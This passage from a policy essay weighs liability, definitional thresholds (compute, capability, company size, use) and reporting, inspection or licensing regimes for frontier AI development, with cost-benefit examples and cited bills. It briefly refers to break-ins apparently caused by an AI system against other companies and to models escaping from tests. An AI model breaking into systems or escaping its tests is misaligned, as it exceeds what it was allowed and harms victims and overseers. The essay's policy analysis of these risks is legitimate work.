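A developer that had to pay for all the harm it caused would have a reason to take every precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented. It would also know far more about its models than a regulator does when choosing those precautions. This is a good argument for liability, but it assumes that the developer can pay, that victims can find out who harmed them, and that money can repair the damage.

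Suppose a safety measure costs $300 million and removes a 0.1 percent chance of a disaster that would do $5 trillion of damage. The measure saves the public an expected $5 billion. A developer worth $100 billion can't lose more than $100 billion, so the measure saves it an expected $100 million and is a bad investment. A developer worth $1 trillion would save an expected $1 billion and should adopt it. Insolvency is therefore a smaller problem for a company as valuable as Anthropic than for a young one with a powerful model and few assets, which revenue thresholds unfortunately exempt.

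Secrecy weakens liability in a similar way. The two victims that Anthropic could reach learned of the break-ins only when the company told them. If only one victim in four discovers who attacked it, a developer can expect to pay for a quarter of the harm. Courts could in principle correct this by awarding four times the loss, but nobody knows the true fraction, and larger awards would bankrupt the developer sooner.

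Some harms are also beyond compensation. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds work only if somebody can pay for the harm afterwards, which nobody could do after an existential catastrophe. The essay concludes that only licensing, independent testing and a power to stop the work can deal with that risk. Its argument is persuasive about compensation but incomplete about deterrence, since an AI company's managers have an obvious personal interest in avoiding a catastrophe. They may still misjudge the risk, or decide that a rival will take it if they don't. Kwon and Casper argue that the first company to develop a transformative internal model would gain advantages that keep growing, which encourages companies to accept weaker security to get there.

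Congress could strengthen liability. Representative Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make a developer liable when its AI system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful for a person, according to National Law Review. Hugging Face might then be able to sue without proving that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in. Proving intent is the main difficulty under federal hacking law. The draft would not help a victim that never learned who was responsible.

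Congress could also deal with insolvency by requiring developers to buy insurance, as it has required of nuclear operators since 1957. Insurers would have a reason to check a developer's precautions, although they have little history to use in setting prices. But a duty to buy insurance before training starts is itself a law that applies before release. Better liability rules might be enough for ordinary break-ins, but the case for relying on them is much weaker when the damage exceeds the developer's assets or nobody traces it to the developer.

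### Where to draw the line

A speaker on a16z's podcast argued that every definition of AI so far has soon looked silly, so lawmakers can only regulate how people use it. If that is right, any law about development would either miss dangerous models or cover harmless ones.

| Basis for the rule | When a developer knows that the rule applies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Before training | An efficient model can be dangerous below the threshold |
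| Capability | Usually after training | A developer that finds a danger takes on new duties, so it has a reason not to look |
| Size of the company | When it sets its budget | A smaller company can build a dangerous model |
| Use | When somebody puts the model to work | Training is not covered |

Computation is easy to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. But *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) points out that computation is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. Computation can be a poor proxy for capability, as OpenAI's o1 showed in September 2024. The model works through a problem before answering, and Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. O1-mini almost certainly fell below the computation threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that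 the governor vetoed later that month.

Counting the computation is also becoming harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computation used to generate artificial training data, or a failed run that the developer restarts from a saved copy. If a model covered by the law produces a more efficient design, legislators would have to decide whether the law also covers a small model built to that design. Legislators could settle all of these questions, but two states might settle them differently, and a developer could arrange its training to stay below the threshold.

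Lawmakers could update the threshold, though not always quickly. In the 1990s, the United States restricted supercomputer exports based on the machines' theoretical speed. According to Bullock and colleagues, ordinary computers kept exceeding the limit, and eventually the measure itself became useless. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

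An agency could act faster if Congress expressly let it write the definition. In 2010 the Energy Department decided that a "small electric motor" could have up to 3 horsepower, and a court accepted this under *Chevron* because the statute was ambiguous. Bullock and colleagues think a court would be less likely to uphold such a definition after *Loper Bright*. A law that used the term "frontier model" without expressly letting the agency define it would be open to the same dispute.

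A test based on capability is closer to what people fear. An early version of SB 1047 covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2024. Since developers usually can't measure capability until training is over, this kind of test suits a rule about internal deployment better than a rule about training. Bullock and colleagues also discuss defining a frontier model by how unfamiliar it is, much as chemical law singles out substances that are not on an official list. A model would leave the category once regulators understood it, but someone would have to decide when they understood it well enough.

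Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate companies rather than individual models. In their sample text, the law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Safe Superintelligence could meet this test without selling anything. Regulators could also examine risks that no single model creates. A developer might have a capable agent that lacks information about biological weapons and a weaker model that has it, and the danger would come from using them together. If companies reported regularly, regulators would not have to decide when a model that changes every night becomes a new model.

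A company could try to avoid the threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one. The spread of dangerous abilities to companies that spend much less may be a more serious problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach might then be inadequate, and that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. Their sample text also doesn't remove the problem of definition, because it has to define "covered" research, partly by whether the research aims at human-level reasoning.

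Laws about how AI is used also have problems with definitions. Texas considered a bill, HB 1709, that would have required impact assessments for AI systems involved in decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a small business might have needed an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. They conclude that such laws can burden far more people than a law that applied to only a few developers would.

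That criticism doesn't apply to a narrow rule about internal use, such as one for models that can change a developer's training code. Few companies use models this way. A size test could determine which companies have to report, and a use test could determine what they report. The a16z speaker is right that no definition will stay accurate for long, but a rough one may be good enough if a company covered by mistake only has to do some paperwork.

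### Benefits and costs

Perault's main objection to rules on development is that they favour large companies, which can afford the lawyers and engineers needed to comply. A threshold of $1 billion in spending spares most start-ups this disadvantage, but it doesn't help a newcomer that is about to cross it and compete with OpenAI.

Slow approvals could do more damage than the rules themselves. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, warns that a shortage of the private assessors required by the FRONTIER Act could work like a ban. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office study the assessor market every year, which might reveal a shortage but wouldn't itself add assessors.

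Regulators' files could also leak. Kwon and Casper accept that developers have legitimate trade secrets, but argue that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and drug companies already protect such information. The danger depends on what the government collects. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let officials demand a model's weights, which would give spies a second place to steal them from. Officials could avoid this by testing the model on the developer's own computers, and a report on who has access to a model doesn't need to include the weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that even a statute describing which algorithms are dangerous could reveal secrets.

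Opponents also worry that foreign developers will overtake American ones. The notes to a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated* claim that uncertainty about regulation is already pushing researchers toward Chinese open models. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) quotes the Senate majority leader, John Thune, as saying that Congress can add guardrails without harming America's position in the race at all. That is too optimistic about any rule that makes a developer wait. But if a rival government stole the weights of an unreleased model, the United States could lose more of its lead than from a month's delay. A law that improved security might therefore protect that lead, particularly if competition causes companies to spend too little on security.

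### Reporting, inspection and permission

A law that applies before release could require reporting, inspection or permission, though much of the debate treats these as a single proposal. Under a reporting law, the developer must tell the government certain facts but can keep working. Inspection lets an official or an independent assessor check those facts while the work continues. Under a permission system, such as licensing, the developer can't start until someone approves.

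An emergency power to stop a model, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, requires the government to show that the model is dangerous, whereas a licence requires the developer to show that it is safe enough. If nobody knows whether the model is dangerous, only the licence requirement would hold up the work.

Politicians often combine these remedies. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework includes incident reports, continuous testing by government and independent experts, and audits that developers must pass before releasing a model (MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). The audits act as permission only for release. Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI* praises the framework for relying on a standards agency whose guidance is usually voluntary. That praise would be misplaced if failing an audit against the agency's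 standards could stop a release.

Supporters of requiring permission cite older industries as precedent. Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, says that banks, drug makers and nuclear operators have long had to "meet public terms before they do business" (Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*). She was endorsing Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan to require AI companies valued at $1 billion or more to get the consent of Congress to do business, with a new approval every ten years (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026)). A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar applies more directly to training, because it would require companies to get authorisation to develop certain advanced models (Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*).

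Other supporters of earlier oversight propose milder measures. Asad Ramzanali, an AI policy specialist at Vanderbilt University, told a Senate hearing in July that government biologists and nuclear weapons experts should help test models before deployment, and that self-certification was not enough (EIN Presswire's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*). The computer scientist Dawn Song has criticised rushed AI bills, but she proposes more transparency about how companies design and develop models (Fortune 2024). Ball and Ramakrishnan think some transparency requirements are warranted and take no position on stricter measures.

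The remedies need different amounts of support from the four premises.

| Premise | Reporting | Inspection | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm can arise before release | It is plausible enough to investigate | It is plausible, and companies may miss or hide the signs | It is likely or severe enough that waiting for evidence would be reckless |
| Liability and self-interest are not enough | Victims and officials can't see what happened | Companies can't be trusted to describe their own failures | Nobody could pay for or undo the harm |
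| Legislators can draw a line | A rough line will do | Inspectors also need to know which systems to examine | The law needs a clear line and a standard for approval |
| Benefits exceed costs | The cost is mostly staff time | The cost includes experts and some risk of leaks | The cost includes delay, lost competition and possible gains for foreign rivals |

Suppose, for illustration, that reporting costs all developers together $100 million a year, licensing costs $10 billion a year in delays, and the disaster that both are meant to prevent would cost $1 trillion. Reporting would then be worth its cost if it lowered the yearly chance of the disaster by 1 in 10,000, while licensing would have to lower it by 1 in 100. Reporting might achieve nothing, though, if officials ignored the reports or companies lied in them. Kwon and Casper suggest fines that grow with revenue, or personal liability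 for executives who knowingly misrepresent their internal systems. Both penalties depend on someone discovering the lie, which is a good reason to add at least occasional inspections.

### Disagreements about facts and about risk

Many of the disputes are factual, such as how often models escape from tests, whether an inspector would have noticed the warning signs at OpenAI, how far ahead of China American developers are, and how many qualified assessors exist. Reuters also reports President Trump's view that existing authorities are adequate, which is a claim about the law that anyone can check against the statutes.

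Developers hold much of the evidence about escapes and near misses. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the chief task of regulation, at least for now, is to reduce this kind of uncertainty. Even someone who doubts the first premise therefore has a reason to support reporting, because the reports could show that the doubt was justified. A defender of use-only rules might answer that temporary reporting duties tend to become permanent and stricter. Congress could limit that risk with an expiry date. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan, for example, ends its transparency and audit duties after three years unless Congress renews them (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)).

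People could agree on the evidence and still disagree about how much risk to accept. Suppose two people agree that licensing would cost $10 billion a year and lower the yearly chance of the $1 trillion disaster by 1 in 200. Licensing would then save an average of $5 billion a year, half of what it costs. One of them might still want it, because the people who would suffer in the disaster never agreed to the risk and would receive little of the profit. The other might reply that delays would also harm people, such as patients who would wait longer for a treatment that AI could help discover.
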